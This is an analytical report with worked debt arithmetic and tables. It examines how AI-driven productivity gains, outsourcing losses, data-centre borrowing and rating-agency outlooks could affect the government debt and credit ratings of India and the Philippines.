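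Suppose debt is 80 per cent of GDP, the interest rate is 7 per cent and the primary budget is balanced. If the economy grows by 10 per cent, the debt ratio falls to 80 × 1.07 ÷ 1.10 = 77.8 per cent. If AI raises growth to 10.5 per cent, the ratio falls to 77.5 per cent. The extra half-point of growth lowers the ratio by about 0.35 points in a year, or 1.6 points if it lasts for five years.

India's actual figures are similar. Fitch expects the country's debt to fall from 84.4 per cent of GDP in the year to March 2026 to around 79 per cent five years later, with nominal growth of 10.5 per cent. If interest averages 7 per cent, that forecast implies primary deficits of about 1.5 per cent of GDP a year. If growth were half a point lower and deficits were unchanged, debt would end at 80.7 per cent, eliminating about a third of the expected fall.

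Half a point is within the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1 point a year for India's possible gain from AI. Moody's gave a higher figure in its February note, an average productivity gain of 1.5 per cent a year across 106 countries. A gain of that size would lower the ratio in the example by about one point a year. But it is above most estimates for rich economies, and many of the 106 countries have much less office work for AI to do. Moody's also warned governments not to expect an immediate windfall.

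A productivity gain also helps with debt only if it raises GDP in money terms. If foreign clients take the whole gain through lower prices, the Indian government still owes the same number of rupees and has no more income to tax.

### If outsourcing shrinks

If an industry that produces 7 per cent of GDP, as India's IT industry does, lost a tenth of its output in one year and the displaced workers found no other work, nominal growth would fall from 10 to about 9.3 per cent. The government would lose tax revenue equal to a fifth of the lost output, or 0.14 per cent of GDP, and spend another 0.10 per cent on support.

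| Case | Interest rate | Nominal growth | Primary balance | Debt after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 7% | 10% | 0 | 77.8% |
| AI raises growth | 7% | 10.5% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Outsourcing shrinks | 7% | 9.3% | −0.24% | 78.6% |
| Outsourcing shrinks and lenders charge more | 8% | 9.3% | −0.24% | 79.3% |

Debt still falls from 80 per cent in every case, because the rest of the economy keeps growing. The loss of outsourcing work makes the ratio about 0.7 points higher than it would have been. If growth then returns to 10 per cent but the industry never recovers, the extra deficit continues, and the difference reaches about 1.6 points after five years.

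The example assumes that nobody finds another job, which exaggerates the damage, but it leaves out the shops, landlords and drivers who depend on outsourcing workers' spending. The rise in interest costs in the last row would take years, because a higher rate applies only to new debt and to old debt that the government refinances.

### Earnings in foreign currency

Outsourcing matters more to India and the Philippines than its share of jobs suggests, partly because it earns foreign currency, which the debt equation leaves out. Foreign clients pay in dollars, pounds or euros, which the two countries can use to buy oil and other imports. If those earnings fall, their currencies may weaken, making imports more expensive and debts in foreign currency harder to repay.

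For some governments, this could do more damage than the lost taxes. Suppose a fifth of a government's debt, equal to 16 per cent of GDP, is in dollars. If the currency loses a tenth of its value against the dollar, that part of the debt costs 11 per cent more in local currency, and total debt rises by about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

India has more protection than that example suggests. Moody's counts India's domestic sources of finance and sound external position among its strengths, according to Business Standard's *Moody's raises India FY27 growth forecast to 7%, flags inflation risks* (2026). Software and business services exports are worth about 8.5 per cent of GDP, so losing a tenth of them would cost about $34 billion a year if GDP is roughly $4 trillion. Fitch expects India to have $733 billion in foreign exchange reserves by March 2027, which could cover such a loss for some time. But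 Moody's already expects costly energy, weaker demand abroad and lower remittances from the Middle East to put pressure on India's foreign earnings.

The Philippines depends on fewer sources of foreign income. When Moody's affirmed the country's rating in August, it named remittances and service exports among the main supports for medium-term growth (*Moody's affirms Philippines' Baa2 rating*). It expected electronics and other goods exports to help only a little. A lasting fall in outsourcing revenue would therefore weaken part of the stated case for the rating.

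### The ratings of India and the Philippines

All three large agencies rate both countries as investment grade. S&P and Fitch's BBB− corresponds to Moody's Baa3, BBB to Baa2 and BBB+ to Baa1.

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa3, stable | Baa2, stable |
| S&P | BBB, stable | BBB+, stable |
| Fitch | BBB− | BBB, negative |
| Government debt | 84.4% of GDP (Fitch) | Peak of about 58% of GDP (Moody's) |
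| Real growth expected by Moody's | 7% in the year to March 2027 | 3.6% in 2026, 5.3% in 2027 |
| Outsourced services | Exports of about 8.5% of GDP | Revenue of more than 8.5% of GDP |

A change in growth affects India's debt ratio more than the Philippines' because India's ratio is higher. At the interest and growth rates in the worked example, an extra half-point of growth would lower India's ratio by 0.37 points in a year and the Philippines' by 0.26.

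The Philippines has a different weakness, which is the share of government revenue that goes to interest. Moody's expects that share to exceed 14 per cent over the next two to three years, compared with a median of roughly 9 per cent for countries with Baa ratings. If outsourcing shrank by a tenth, and GDP and government revenue both fell by 0.85 per cent as a result, the share would rise only from 14.0 to 14.1 per cent, so the country's gap with its peers has other causes.

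Moody's explained both ratings without blaming AI. It said India's rating is held down by high debt, the cost of servicing that debt and low income per head. It attributed the slump in the Philippines to expensive food and energy and to lower public spending after an investigation into flood-control projects. Growth there fell to 2.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in 16 years, but Moody's regards most of the weakness as temporary.

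AI would have to produce a large and lasting gain to lift India's rating. Moody's wants to see India's debt become much more affordable, with durable new revenue, a smaller deficit and a significant fall in debt. It doesn't expect debt to fall materially over the next two to three years. Faster growth would help, but a government could easily spend the extra revenue.

### Borrowing for data centres and power

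Public investment in AI can raise debt years before it raises output. In its February note, Moody's found that government spending labelled as AI was usually a fraction of 1 per cent of GDP, but related projects can be much larger. China's state electricity grid companies plan to spend 5 trillion yuan ($722 billion), about 4 per cent of GDP, expanding the grid for AI and data centres. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund announced a $20 billion project, equal to 9 per cent of GDP. A new South Korean fund plans to invest 5.7 per cent of GDP over five years in high-tech industries, including AI and chips.

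Much of this spending doesn't appear in the government's budget. If a state-owned electricity company borrows to build power lines for data centres, its debt may be counted separately from the government's. But if the data centres use less power than expected and the company can't repay, the government may have to rescue it. Moody's called this kind of exposure "indirect but potentially material".

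Such a project has to raise GDP noticeably before it pays for itself through taxes. If a government borrows 1 per cent of GDP at 7 per cent, the interest costs 0.07 per cent of GDP a year. If it collects a fifth of any extra output in tax, the project must raise annual GDP by 0.35 per cent to cover that interest. A power grid that also serves factories might do this. A data centre that employs few people and buys most of its equipment abroad would be less likely to, unless local companies became more productive by using it.

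Governments also take a risk by waiting. Moody's described a choice between taking on more fiscal risk now and joining any AI-driven growth later. Renting computing power abroad, where practical, is a cheaper way to start.

### How Moody's view of AI has changed

In September 2025 Moody's Ratings gave probabilities for three courses that AI could take by 2030, described in BasisPoint Insight's *Moody's Warns AI Could Redefine Sovereign and Corporate Credit by 2030* (2025):

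- Progress stalls after 2025 (40 per cent). Companies use AI for small efficiency gains, with modest effects on credit.
- Progress continues steadily (50 per cent). AI carries out long tasks with little supervision, and companies and governments reorganise around it.
- Artificial general intelligence arrives (10 per cent). Mass displacement weakens government revenue, while some countries gain enormously.

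AI's progress during 2026, including the jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index, has ruled out a stall after 2025. Removing that scenario from the original odds leaves about 83 per cent for steady progress and 17 per cent for artificial general intelligence. This calculation is crude, because the speed of progress in 2026 should also have changed the balance between the two.

Moody's expected AI vendors to gain at their customers' expense even if progress was steady. It warned that a growing share of companies' value could move to a few suppliers of models and computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody's Says*. If a country's AI suppliers are all foreign, this shift would also move taxable profits abroad.

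Moody's had also identified the gap between countries in a report before its outlook for 2027. In that report, it attributed the lag in Latin America and other emerging markets to limited funding, weak computing infrastructure and a shortage of digital skills, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moody's Flags Uneven AI Gains Across Industries*. The press paraphrase of the new outlook mentions computing, infrastructure and skills but not funding, although borrowing has become more expensive.

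Two of the six risks in the January 2026 report concerned AI. One was that AI would disappoint investors and share prices would fall, and the other was that it would work so well that companies would quickly lay off office workers. Moody's presented neither as its main expectation. The February note added the cost to governments of preparing for AI. In July, the agency wrote that stock market valuations depended partly on AI delivering productivity gains, as reported in ANI's *Moody's: Higher Costs, AI to Shape Markets* (2026).

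By November, Moody's global outlooks focused more on disappointing returns from AI. Moody's expected AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027, according to ABC Color's *Moody's anticipa presiones crediticias y una prueba de rentabilidad para la IA* (2026). The Daily Pioneer quoted a sentence from the sovereign outlook that listed weak AI returns, higher interest rates and new geopolitical shocks as risks. That list did not include job losses from AI, though the full outlook may discuss them elsewhere.

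In July 2026, Moody's Analytics, the separate forecasting company, described a "K-shaped" world economy in which countries and industries connected to the AI boom pull ahead and others fall behind, according to Outlook Business.

### Countries that export AI hardware

Several Asian economies already earn money from AI by selling the equipment it runs on. S&P reports strong technology exports from China, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, according to Free Press Journal's *Asia-Pacific Growth Set To Slow To 4.4% In 2027* (2026). Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam show that an emerging market can gain from the boom before its own companies make much use of AI. S&P considers India's exposure to AI-related exports relatively limited. It still expects India's economy to grow by 7 per cent in each of the years to March 2027 and March 2028, mainly because of household consumption,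 public investment and exports of other goods.

Export totals overstate what a hardware boom adds to the economy and the tax base. A factory that imports $800 million of parts and assembles them into servers it exports for $1 billion adds $200 million to GDP. A call-centre company with the same export revenue but $200 million of imported costs adds $800 million, four times as much.

The boom also depends on a small group of customers. Moody's expects the five largest American cloud companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The $800 billion they are expected to invest in 2026 already exceeds the $644 billion in cash they generated, after dividends, in the year to June. If lenders become less willing to cover the gap, orders for chips and servers could fall quickly. S&P expects growth in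 technology exports to slow gradually anyway, as spending on AI infrastructure rises less quickly.

Hardware exporters and outsourcing countries therefore face different risks. Malaysia's main risk is that AI disappoints and companies stop building data centres. India's bigger risk is that AI becomes good enough to replace its software and support services. Fitch lists customer-service outsourcing among the services at risk of displacement, according to TechNode Global. An AI crash would also threaten India, because its clients might cut their technology budgets and foreign investors might withdraw money.

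The investment boom can raise interest costs even for a government with no connection to AI. S&P Global's *How We Rate Emerging and Frontier Markets* warns that governments and AI companies will compete for funding, which could squeeze weaker borrowers into 2027. If interest on the entire debt in the worked example rose by half a point, the ratio would be 0.36 points higher after a year, slightly more than the benefit of an extra half-point of growth. In practice the cost would build up gradually as old debt came due. Competition from AI companies would be only one cause of higher rates, alongside inflation and governments' own deficits.

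Fitch sees similar pressure on governments. It expects refinancing at current rates to raise average interest costs and widen deficits, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *惠譽明年全球主權評級展望中性* (2026) reports that Fitch could also lower its neutral outlook for sovereigns to "deteriorating" if AI shares fell sharply. All three agencies discuss AI, but their outlooks for 2027 cover investment and borrowing costs more than displaced workers.

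### Whether a one-year outlook can capture slow change

A gradual loss of jobs is hard to detect in a one-year outlook. Suppose India's IT industry shrank by half over ten years and the workers who lost their jobs produced nothing else. Each year the economy would lose a further 0.35 per cent or so of GDP, and the government would lose a fifth of that in tax. If government debt started at 80 per cent of GDP, it would be only about 0.3 points higher after the first year than without the decline. After ten years it would be about 6 points higher, even without any extra social spending.

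Ordinary forecast revisions are larger than that yearly loss. In September 2026 Moody's raised its forecast for India's growth in one financial year from 6 to 7 per cent. It expects Philippine growth to rise by 1.7 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point would be very hard to detect among such changes.

Ratings and their outlooks cover a longer period. S&P, for example, expects the conditions behind its stable outlook on India to support the rating over the next 24 months, according to Prokerala's *S&P affirms India's 'BBB' credit rating with stable outlook* (2026). But ratings rarely change. Moody's has kept India at Baa3 since June 2020, and Fitch has kept it at BBB− since 2006, so an unchanged rating in 2027 would be weak evidence of whether AI had begun to displace workers.

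An annual outlook suits sudden events better than gradual ones. A fall in AI shares or a jump in bond yields could affect governments within months, so Moody's can reasonably give these risks more space in an outlook for 2027. Slow job displacement fits better in scenarios like those the agency published for 2030. Moody's could link its outlooks to such scenarios by reporting each year on wage-tax receipts, service exports and entry-level hiring in the most exposed countries. A small change in the same direction for several years would be more informative than any single year's growth figure.
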